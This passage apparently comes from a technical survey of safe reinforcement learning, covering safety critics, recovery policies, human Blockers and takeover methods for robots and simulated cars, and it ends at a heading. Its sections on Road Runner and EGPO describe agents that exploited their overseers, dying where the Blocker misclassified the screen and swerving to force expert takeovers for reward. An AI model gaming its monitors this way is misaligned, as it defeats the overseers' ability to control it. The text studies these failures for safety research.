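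Earlier methods mostly trained a single policy to both earn reward and avoid risk, often using a penalty such as a Lagrangian one. In Recovery RL, the task policy needs no penalty because the gate blocks the risky actions it proposes.

### Why the system records an action that never happened

Suppose the task policy proposes moving forward, towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves the robot back instead. If the system stores the action the robot actually took, the task policy learns from the step back and the reward that followed. It learns nothing about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing to move forward indefinitely.

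Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the step before training the task policy. They replace the executed action with the proposed one and keep the real outcome:

$$(s,\; a_{\text{recovery}},\; s',\; r) \;\longrightarrow\; (s,\; a_{\text{proposed}},\; s',\; r)$$

In the relabelled data, moving forward at this point takes the robot backwards, as if the obstacle had a spring in front of it. The task policy learns that the action it proposed makes no progress and tries another. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the action the robot carried out, since they have to learn what each action does. Without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the block task.

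Relabelling suits off-policy algorithms. On-policy algorithms such as PPO are more delicate, and Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, argue that relabelled recovery steps bias their updates. Their correction leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but keeps their consequences:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in R]\;\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Bigr)\cdot \text{return}\Bigr]$$

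Here $R$ is the region where the task policy has control, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 inside it and 0 outside. The return covers the whole episode, so a failed recovery still counts against the actions that made it necessary. The method also trains the agent to imitate the recovery controller, but only on recoveries that succeeded.

On three simulated walking robots, Daneshmand and colleagues' agent had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than standard PPO. These figures assume a working recovery controller already exists and exclude any falls from training it. The result on Ant, a four-legged robot, is more telling. Its recovery controller was poor, with 8.7% of interventions ending in a fall, yet the agent reached the target reward in all ten runs, while a PPO version of Recovery RL with relabelling never did.

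The task policy and the recovery policy can also work against each other at the edge of the risky region. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot forward and the recovery policy drives it back, so it makes no progress, sometimes even after both policies have finished training. The paper's method adds a bonus to the reward when the task policy proposes an action similar to the recovery action in a high-risk state. This significantly reduced violations in the navigation tests.

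### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks: three in which the agent navigated using its position, one in which it navigated using camera images, and two in which it extracted a block. They compared it with five earlier safe methods, including SQRL. Four of the five had a safety critic trained on the same recorded failures, so the comparison mostly tests how a method uses the critic rather than whether it has one.

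The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. The earlier methods tended to complete the task about as often but with many more violations.

The hardware test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose delicate arms make mistakes expensive. The robot had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only small images from an overhead camera. The ratio was three times better than the next best method's. The test is weaker evidence than the simulations because it had only three runs per method and two comparison methods, one of which did not account for safety.

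Most of the benefit depended on what the agent learned before it started. In the block task, results became much worse when Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the pretraining on recorded failures. Results declined much less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. The agent also needed far fewer recorded steps than the 20,000 they had supplied. It did well with 1,000, and performance fell significantly only below that.

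They also checked which component was at fault when a violation occurred. The recovery policy was already in control in 95% to 98% of violations in the block task and 83% to 86% in the position-based maze. In these cases, the critic's estimate had crossed the threshold, but the recovery policy took over too late or could not prevent the violation. In a harder block task with a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was in control in 27% to 55% of violations. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, because the critic had rated the action as safe.

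These two kinds of error need different remedies. The surgical robot needed a better critic, and a better recovery policy would not have helped. For cases where the critic detects danger but recovery fails, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor instead.

### Which policy the estimate should assume

The critic's equation includes the next action, $a'$, so the estimated risk depends on which policy acts from then on. Early in training, if the data comes from a random policy, even a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones tend to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training the critic on the actions of a policy that the critic already filters.

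Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the recovery policy will take over. They compare the task policy to a learner driver who has gone off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. With an instructor ready to take the wheel, the same road is safe enough to practise on. Under this assumption, an action counts as risky only if the recovery policy couldn't rescue the agent afterwards, so the agent can explore far more of the environment.

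The experiments compared the new method with Recovery RL on five simulated tasks. In a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, an unconstrained agent had 12,375 violations during training, Recovery RL had 408 and the new method had 236. The finished Recovery RL agent earned a return of only 1.2, compared with 14.1 for the new method and 12.6 for the unconstrained agent. Recovery RL's critic had kept the agent safe largely by preventing it from doing the task. On the most complex robot, however, the new method had more violations than Recovery RL, 706 compared with 546.

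In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the critic more cautious by training it to err towards overestimating risk. They prove an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure at every round of training, and analyse how much this caution slows the agent's improvement. Srinivasan and colleagues also offer a guarantee for SQRL, but they do not claim that their experiments met its conditions. The critic must be correct, its data must cover every situation the agent will meet in the new task, and every safe state must have at least one safe action. Coverage is the hardest condition to meet, because an agent learning a new task gets into new situations.

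### Looking a few steps ahead

Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic estimates risk directly from a state and an action. *Failure-Aware RL*, by Li and colleagues, instead uses a model to predict the next few states that the task policy would reach, one at a time. The system then adds up the predicted violations, giving less weight to later ones.

They tested the difference by putting a Recovery RL critic into their own system and leaving the rest unchanged. The number of training episodes with a failure rose by between 14% and 92% in the four simulated tasks. It rose most in a task that involved hitting a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds, where the consequences of an action take a while to appear.

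In a second test they replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the same predictive model. This also led to more failures in every task, and more than twice as many with the rolling ball. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block tasks, by contrast, the planner had done much better than the learned recovery network. The results probably differ because the two recovery networks were trained differently. The one in Recovery RL was trained only to lower the critic's estimate, so it inherited the critic's errors. Li and colleagues' network was first trained to copy 120 demonstrations of escapes from near-failure, which gave it manoeuvres that a planner would have trouble finding.

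Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also predict over a limited horizon, since a walking robot usually fails over several steps. They train several critics and combine their estimates pessimistically. Their system changes the proposed action as little as possible, whereas Recovery RL would replace it entirely. In simulation, the method reduced catastrophic failures when the researchers pushed the robot or changed the terrain.

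### Handing over when the critic lacks evidence

A critic estimates the risk of every action, including actions unlike any in its data. An estimate may be low only because the data didn't include the danger. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that outputs both a risk and an uncertainty for each action, where the uncertainty reflects how much evidence the critic has. The recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

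The uncertainty comes from treating the critic's output as a distribution with four parameters, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The parameter $m$ gives the estimated risk. The uncertainty about it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\nu$ grows with the strength of the evidence for the estimate. Training penalises the network for high evidence when its prediction is wrong. To check that the number means what it should, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of a robot getting stuck at the same spot. The uncertainty there fell consistently as the data increased.

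In Shithil and Liu's main experiment, a real robot arm learned to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard. They counted excessive force or entry into a forbidden area around other components as an unsafe event. They trained each method from scratch in three separate three-hour sessions, and the table gives the averages. The first row is the SERL software without a safety filter. The other three methods share one recovery policy, trained on 200 recordings of a person steering the robot out of near-failures.

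| What triggers recovery | Unsafe events per session | Success of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 71% |
| Risk, with a critic like SQRL's | 35 | 68% |
| Risk only, with SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| Risk or lack of evidence (full SEVI) | 15 | 83% |

The two middle rows are nearly the same, so the more elaborate critic adds little by itself. Almost all the improvement over the older critic comes from also handing over when there is little evidence. Safety filters don't usually raise the success rate this much. In the two simulated tasks, the success rate rose slightly more, but unsafe events fell by a smaller proportion. In the task of carrying a nut to a peg, unsafe events fell from 450 during training without a filter to 310 with the full system.

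Shithil and Liu also tested how well the critics recognise unsafe attempts when conditions change, by putting unfamiliar objects near the motherboard and rearranging the cables. The share of unsafe attempts that SEVI caught fell from 82% under familiar conditions to 57%. Under the changed conditions, the SQRL-style critic caught 51%, and a group of five critics whose disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty caught 43%. A filter that misses more than four in ten unsafe attempts after such changes cannot be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, and Shithil and Liu do not claim that SEVI prevents every violation.

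SEVI and Failure-Aware RL both train the task policy on the actions the robot carried out, without relabeling them. Their agents start from successful demonstrations and so already have a roughly correct policy, which may be why they work without the relabeling that Recovery RL needed. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Counting the staged failures

The figures for violations during training exclude the violations that people staged beforehand. SEVI offers the clearest comparison because its failures all happened on the same robot and task. Shithil and Liu recorded 50 failed attempts to set the filter's two thresholds, and the filter then prevented about 41 unsafe events per session. Calibration alone therefore took more failures than the filter prevented in one session, but they used the same thresholds in all three sessions, and the filter prevented about 123 unsafe events in total.

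Training the critic also required failures, but Shithil and Liu do not give the total. Their study of a single trouble spot used 200 for training and 50 for testing. If a critic needed 200 failures in addition to the 50 for calibration, the number of failures prevented would not match the number used until the seventh three-hour session.

In Recovery RL, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps in the block task were violations, as were 649 of the 6,000 on the surgical robot. Because an episode ends at its first violation, the surgical robot would have to avoid a collision in 649 episodes to make up for the collisions staged to collect the data. In the block task, 1,000 steps also gave good results. If that smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18, so far fewer would have to be avoided later to make up for them.

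Li and colleagues' real robot trained for only 50 episodes per task. Before that, people spent 10 to 20 minutes guiding it into failures by remote control, as part of recording 40 to 80 demonstrations of all kinds. The number of failures they staged was probably of the same order as the number they prevented. Zhang and colleagues' data involved even more failures. Half of it came from the training run of an unconstrained agent, and such agents had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations per run, depending on the task. Collecting such data on a real robot would cause most of the accidents that the data was meant to prevent.

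Staging failures for a single training run may therefore reduce the total number of failures only slightly or not at all. It is worthwhile when the same critic protects many runs. Zhang and colleagues added their finished critic and recovery policy to an agent that another algorithm had trained without regard to safety. In the task with the simple robot, the share of test episodes with a violation dropped from 75% to zero, while the return fell from 12.6 to 10.6.

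Staging failures is also worthwhile when they do less harm than accidental ones. In a simulator, a failure uses only computing time. With a real robot, an operator can approach the obstacle slowly, stop at the first contact and use a cheap object in place of a fragile one. The forbidden zone can even be imaginary. In an additional test with the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues told it to stay out of an invisible region in the middle of an empty workspace, where a violation damaged nothing. Designers can protect real equipment in the same way by drawing the boundary some distance outside the true danger, but they then have to know where the danger is.

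Catastrophes, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, cannot be staged in the real world to give the critic examples, because even one would be unacceptable. The data has to come from simulation, records of past accidents or near misses, and how good the critic is depends on how closely they resemble the real event.

People also cannot stage failures they have not thought of. In simulation, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to the pretrained policy's actions and recording the resulting failures, which matched those the agent was likely to produce later. On the real robot, they went back to choosing the failures by hand.

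## A human who blocks dangerous actions, and the classifier trained to replace them

A person watching the agent can stop even an accident that nobody had planned for, as long as they see it coming. But training takes millions of steps, too many for anyone to watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe. They had a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions for a few hours, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to take over.

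### A program between the agent and its environment

The study builds on a protocol by Abel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Atari experiments. In this protocol, a program sits between the agent and its environment. It passes actions to the environment and returns states and rewards to the agent, and a human can change any of them. The program needs no access to the agent's internals, so it works with any learning algorithm. But the agent cannot ask the human questions, and the human doesn't know what the agent has already learned.

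In a small grid world, the program can store every state-action pair the human blocks in a table. Once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action, the table is complete and the human can leave. A table fails with camera images because they almost never repeat exactly, so Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the human's decisions instead. The classifier replaces the human if it does well on examples held back from training. Otherwise, the human keeps labelling.

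The human needs only a rough idea of what each action is worth. Suppose that the human's estimates $Q_H$ are never more than $\beta$ away from the true values $Q^*$, and that the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one. The best action always passes, because at worst its own estimate is $\beta$ too low and a rival's is $\beta$ too high. Any other action $a$ that passes satisfies

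$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_H(s,a)-\beta \;\ge\; \max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-3\beta \;\ge\; \max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-4\beta.$$

In the lava world, where the penalty for a fall is 200 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, estimates that are off by 10 are still accurate enough to block every step into the lava. Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action. An agent that chooses a suboptimal action at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $400\beta$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

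They tested the protocol in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with a program in place of the human. The program blocked any action that would take the paddle over a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was penalized for speeding but never blocked was performing almost as well as the protected one. But its total return over training was about five times worse, because it had to break the limit to learn about it.

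### How the Blocker learns from a person

Saunders and colleagues used a human overseer, a role two of the researchers took on themselves. They slowed the game down so that the overseer could check each proposed action against the current screen. If the overseer judged an action catastrophic, the system carried out a safe one instead and gave the agent a penalty in place of the reward. They had no formal definition of a catastrophe, so the overseer blocked actions that would be unacceptable even from a beginner and allowed moves that were merely bad.

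Each step produced a training example made up of a screen, an action and a label recording whether the human had blocked the action. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker, a small image-recognition network, to predict the labels. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks every action that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than an unnecessary block, so they chose the threshold to avoid misses on the examples they had. But if the threshold is too low, the Blocker stops so many actions that the agent cannot learn the game.

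The Blocker then oversaw the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours, and the human did not return. The Blocker stays in place permanently, with fixed weights. Its task is narrower than a safety critic's, because it predicts only whether the human would block the current action, while a safety critic predicts whether the action might lead to a violation later.

The system also needs a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted an action. The action that the Blocker rated least dangerous was always allowed, so the agent could not get stuck.

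### Results in three Atari games

Losing a life in an Atari game harms no one, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain game outcomes to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with human, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | none |
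| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The Road Runner figure is a fiftyfold improvement but still amounts to about 100 deaths per million frames. Blocking did not seem to slow learning in any of the games. The protected agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that received only penalties.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. Saunders and colleagues found that it stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents with different network designs or a different learning algorithm, and by an agent previously rewarded for entering the zone.

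In Space Invaders, the penalty deprived the Blocker of examples. The agent starts on the left of the screen. After the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to do so would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

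*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) found a similar effect in a small grid world. Blockers trained on a model-based agent's behaviour caught every bad action at three of the four dataset sizes tested. On average, they also caught more than Blockers trained on a model-free agent's behaviour, probably because the model-based agent had explored a wider range of situations.

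### Why penalties alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the catastrophic action once the human had left. In Pong and Road Runner they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents still went on causing catastrophes in all three games. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1, so there the penalty may simply have been too small.)

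In Pong the cause was catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and colleagues explain that once the agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for going there. Because a neural network uses the same weights for every situation, updates from the rest of the game gradually change what it does near the bottom, until the agent goes there again and has to relearn to avoid it. Zachary Lipton and colleagues named this pattern the Sisyphean curse in 2016. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applies it to a self-driving car, which would have to run people over again from time to time to relearn not to do so.

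There was another possible explanation. The Pong agent chooses its actions at random, according to the probabilities in its policy, so the relapses might just have been unlucky draws. To find out, Saunders and colleagues removed the randomness, switched off learning, or did both. They counted the catastrophes that an agent under the Blocker attempted per episode:

| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
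|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions to a quarter. Removing only the randomness in its choice of actions made them more than six times as frequent, perhaps because an agent that always takes its top choice repeats a mistake until an update changes that choice. The policy also drifted, and even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3.

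The agent with fixed weights and no randomness attempted no catastrophes. Forgetting is therefore a danger particularly during training, and the Blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote. If the bird dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level, where an unskilled agent scores more than on the second level. Agents often learn to die on purpose for the extra points.

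The first Blocker prevented the usual version, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker misclassified this position, presumably because it looks unlike the others in the game, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

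The agent did not need to know about the Blocker to exploit its misses. Random exploration occasionally led to a death that the Blocker missed, the game rewarded it, and the agent learned to repeat it more often. A Blocker's miss rate on accidental deaths is therefore a poor predictor of its miss rate once the agent is rewarded for the deaths it misses. In Pong, by contrast, the game gave no reward for entering the forbidden zone.

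Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Retraining on the corrected labels reduced deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. The first Blocker had reduced deaths only by a factor of 2.5 compared with no oversight.

Label errors still cause trouble in newer detectors. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *FailureSpot* that many researchers label every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still behaving normally. This blurs the boundary between normal behaviour and failure that the detector has to learn. Labelling every moment correctly takes a lot of work, so Ma, Liu and Zhu ask people to do it only for the recordings the detector is most uncertain about.

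Better labels do not help with situations that the human never saw. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations, but this requires a program that recognises every new danger as unfamiliar. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), a direct successor to their work, trains several Blockers on the same human labels to measure how uncertain their judgement is.

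### Dangers that a last-moment block cannot prevent

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that are "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action just beforehand prevents them. The Pong paddle can always move up before it enters the forbidden zone, so the overseer only has to notice when the paddle is near the zone and needs no skill at the game. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the ball is about to pass, the paddle can no longer reach it.

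Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has too much momentum at high speed to brake at the last second. With a braking deceleration of 7 m/s², a car moving at 5 km/h stops within 14 cm, but at 100 km/h it needs 55 metres. If the overseer waits until one metre before a wall to block the accelerator and apply the brakes, the car stops in time at 5 km/h but crashes at 100 km/h.

For the fast car, the overseer has to act at least 55 metres from the wall, plus the distance the car covers while the overseer reacts. At that point the driver might still be about to brake, so the overseer has to predict what the car will do next. This decision is also much harder to teach to a classifier, and a Blocker trained on late blocks will learn to block too late.

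### How rarely the Blocker may miss

Suppose that the agent attempts $N$ catastrophes and that the Blocker misses each one with probability $m$, independently of the others. The chance of getting through training without a catastrophe is $(1-m)^N$. For this to be at least 95% with 10,000 attempts,

$$m \;\le\; 1-0.95^{1/10{,}000} \;\approx\; 0.0000051,$$

or about one miss in 195,000. A Blocker that caught 99.9% of attempts would be expected to let ten catastrophes through. Even at 99.99%, the chance of none at all would be only 37%.

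The penalty makes the Blocker's task easier because the agent learns to attempt fewer catastrophes. After mastering Pong, the agent attempted about one per 100,000 frames, or 1,000 in a run of 100 million frames. At that rate, the Blocker could be allowed to miss about one attempt in 19,500.

A record of no catastrophes is weak evidence that a Blocker's miss rate is as low as one in 195,000. If a Blocker stops all of $n$ attempts, its true miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The Pong results cover about 16 million frames. Based on how often the agent attempted catastrophes early and late in training, the Blocker probably faced between 160 and 1,250 attempts. Stopping all of them is compatible with a miss rate of 0.24% if there were 1,250 attempts, or 1.9% if there were 160. To demonstrate a rate of one in 195,000, the Blocker would have to stop about 585,000 attempts without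 a miss. The tests on other agents add to the evidence, but Saunders and colleagues do not report how many attempts those tests included.

The simplicity of the Pong Blocker's task is a better reason to trust it. It only had to recognise when the paddle was near the bottom of the screen and about to go lower. The Road Runner Blocker had to recognise many ways of dying, and its low death rate early in training did not predict the trick in the corner. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is wrong for an agent that repeats whatever earned it a reward.

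### What has replaced the Blocker

In reinforcement learning, safety critics and recovery policies now do most of the Blocker's work. None of them has eliminated violations.

Similar detectors monitor vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies mostly learn by imitation, but their detectors face much the same problem as the Blocker. A detector usually reads the policy's internal activations and raises an alarm if the attempt seems to be failing. *SAFE* (2025), a widely used example, warns that missing a failure can be far worse than a false alarm, and that its alarm threshold may not carry over to new tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains detectors on successful attempts alone. In simulation, they averaged about 76% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught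 and the share of successes left alone), compared with 50% for guessing.

The method most similar to the Blocker is *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), which trains a mistake detector for a sandwich-making robot, partly on the moments when a human operator took over. Because operators react late, *ValueFormer* labels each mistake as occurring 1.5 seconds before the takeover. With these labels, the detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, compared with 35% when it learned only from hand-marked recordings.

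Two other studies allow a comparison of miss rates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a policy's activations down into features that people can name, such as "gripper about to close", and looks for unusual patterns. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests several detectors, including a simple rule that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time.

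| Detector | Test | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | simulation | 1% | 3% of successful attempts |
| Ahmed and colleagues | real robot, putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot | 3 of 11 | one attempt |
| Sa and colleagues | real robot, sandwiches | 5% not flagged before the operator reacted | 5% of frames |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, simple rule | simulation, two policies | 12% and 48% | 7% of successful attempts |

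An agent that attempts 10,000 catastrophes would need a miss rate about 2,000 times lower than the lowest in the table. The sandwich result measures agreement with the operators, so a mistake they overlooked does not count as a miss.

Detectors also still fail when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a SAFE detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54. But a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. With a second policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

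Some failures are also hard to see. *UniIntervene* (2026) used an image classifier modelled on Li and colleagues' failure predictor as a baseline. The classifier scored only 0.33 on inserting a memory module and 0.25 on folding a towel. The original predictor simulates the next few steps, so these scores may understate how well it works.

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded the simulator's state throughout 66 failed attempts by one policy and restarted many times from each recorded point. If the policy carried on, only 14 of the attempts had any point from which it was likely to succeed at least half the time. A scripted recovery, in which the robot let go of the object if necessary and backed away before trying again, raised this to 33. In 32 attempts, neither response was good enough at any point. For policies that carried on,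 every detector raised its alarm too late in more than half of the attempts that had been recoverable. All the failures were simulated attempts that ran out of time, and the script was the same short routine every time, so a more skilful rescuer might have saved more of them.

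## A human who takes over the controls

A Blocker can change only the next action. That is enough in Pong, where the paddle can always move up, but a car drifting towards a lorry at speed needs several seconds of braking and steering. In a takeover, the overseer does all the braking and steering and then hands the controls back.

A takeover also produces better training data than a block, from which the agent can learn only that an action was wrong. The system records everything the overseer does during a takeover, so the agent can also learn how to get out of danger. These recordings begin in situations caused by the agent's own mistakes, which are rare in ordinary demonstrations. DAgger also collects expert advice in such situations, but in a takeover the car follows that advice.

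### Who is driving, and what the system records

Two drivers share the car during training, so its behaviour matches neither of them exactly. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\pi_h$ the overseer's, and let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if the overseer would override action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Li, Peng and Zhou write the behaviour policy, the mixture that acts in the world, as

$$\pi_b(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a|s)\,G(s),$$

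where $G(s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes something the overseer would override. Suppose that before a bend the agent brakes 70% of the time and accelerates 30% of the time, and that the overseer always overrides acceleration by braking. Then $G(s)$ is 0.3, and the car brakes with probability $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$. The car takes the bend safely every time, although the agent alone would get it wrong on three attempts in ten. This is why researchers test the finished policy with nobody at the wheel.

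At each step, the system stores the state, the agent's proposed action, whether the overseer was in control, the overseer's action if there was one, and the next state. Recovery RL relabels the overseer's action as the agent's before training the task policy. The takeover methods learn the consequences from the action the car carried out, and compare the two actions to learn which one the overseer preferred.

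### EGPO: a program in the instructor's seat

Peng and colleagues model their method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), on a driving lesson, in which the student drives and the instructor grabs the wheel when necessary. The instructor is the trained network whose driving they also recorded to test cloning and conservative Q-learning.

The gate uses the expert network's own policy, $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$, which measures how likely the expert would be to choose action $a$ in state $s$. If this value is below a threshold $\eta$ for the agent's proposed action, the expert drives that step, so nobody has to list the dangers by hand. Peng and colleagues also tried a gate with hand-written rules, which intervened when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Agents trained with it reached their destination in 57% of test episodes, compared with 85% for agents trained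 with the original gate.

The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that adds a bonus for varied actions. It learns from the rewards on all steps, whoever was driving. On the steps the expert drove, EGPO also adds the two extra terms of conservative Q-learning, so the agent learns to prefer the expert's action to its own.

Peng and colleagues trained five agents for about 200,000 steps each, equivalent to 11 hours of driving. Collisions stayed close to zero throughout training. The expert took over most often at the start, and less often as the agents learned to drive acceptably. On unfamiliar roads and without the expert's help, the trained agents reached their destination in 85% of episodes, against 86% for the expert, and averaged 0.56 collisions per episode, against the expert's 1.26. Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the risk during training,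 which depends on how often the expert makes mistakes.

### How an agent exploits its protector

These results depend on a limit on takeovers. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the agent learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road. During training, the expert took over each time and drove on, so the agent kept collecting reward. In the tests, nobody took over, and the agent left the road in every episode.

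Ordinary reward maximisation is enough to teach an agent to force takeovers. Suppose that the agent earns 20 points for arriving, and that halfway through training it arrives in one of ten attempts by itself but in nine of ten if the expert takes over. Driving normally then earns about 2 points on average, and forcing a takeover earns about 18. If the agent swerves by accident and the expert takes over, its return is higher on average, so the learning algorithm makes swerving more frequent.

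To remedy this, EGPO treats takeovers as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. Each step the expert drives has a cost of 1, and Peng and colleagues set the limit to 20 per episode. A second value network estimates how many takeover steps an action will lead to, and a Lagrangian penalty for those steps is added to the agent's objective. In the example, if the expert had to drive 300 steps to reach the destination, a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn the 18 points into a loss of 12. A PID controller adjusts the weight, as in Marvel.

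The table shows how the finished agents drove alone when Peng and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version of EGPO | Episodes completed | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% | 0.56 |
| No limit on takeovers | 0% | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rules for takeovers | 57% | 0.91 |
| Limit on takeovers, but no PID controller | 67% | 0.59 |
| No added preference for the expert's actions | 80% | 0.43 |
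| No reward for driving | 79% | 0.43 |

The limit matters far more than anything else in the table. The agent in the last row did nearly as well as the full method, which is surprising because it received no reward for getting anywhere and learned only from the expert's takeovers. This suggests that a human could train a car without anyone writing a reward function.

### HACO: a human driver and no reward

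Li, Peng and Zhou built their next method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), on that idea. A person sits at a steering wheel with pedals and watches the simulated car. If the car is driving badly or looks likely to get into trouble, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel and drives until it is safe to let go. The system stores no rewards or collisions, so the agent has to learn good driving from when the person took over and what they did.

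It does this with a proxy value function, which plays the part of $Q(s,a)$ but has no reward behind it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - Q(s,\hat a)\bigr)^2 + I(s,a_n)\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $a_n$ is the agent's proposal, $a_h$ the human's action and $\hat a$ whichever of them the car carried out. The second term applies only during takeovers. It raises the value of what the human did and lowers the value of what the agent wanted to do. The first term is the usual Q-learning error without the reward, so its target $y$ is just the discounted value of the next state plus SAC's bonus for varied actions. This term passes the human's preferences back to earlier steps. If the human always brakes before a certain junction, braking there gets a high value, and so do the actions that bring the car to the junction in a state where it can brake.

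Li, Peng and Zhou plotted the learned values on maps of the road. The agent had no explicit information about collisions or which side to prefer when passing, but the values were very low around other vehicles and traffic cones. Where the car could pass another vehicle on either side, values were much higher on the right, the side on which the human usually passed.

The agent maximises its proxy value minus a second estimate, $Q^{\text{int}}$, of the takeover costs to come. The cost of a takeover depends on how far the agent's action was from the human's:

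$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

An action has two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the agent accelerates in a straight line while the human brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake, the cost is 0, even if the human brakes harder.

### Why the agent pays only for the first step

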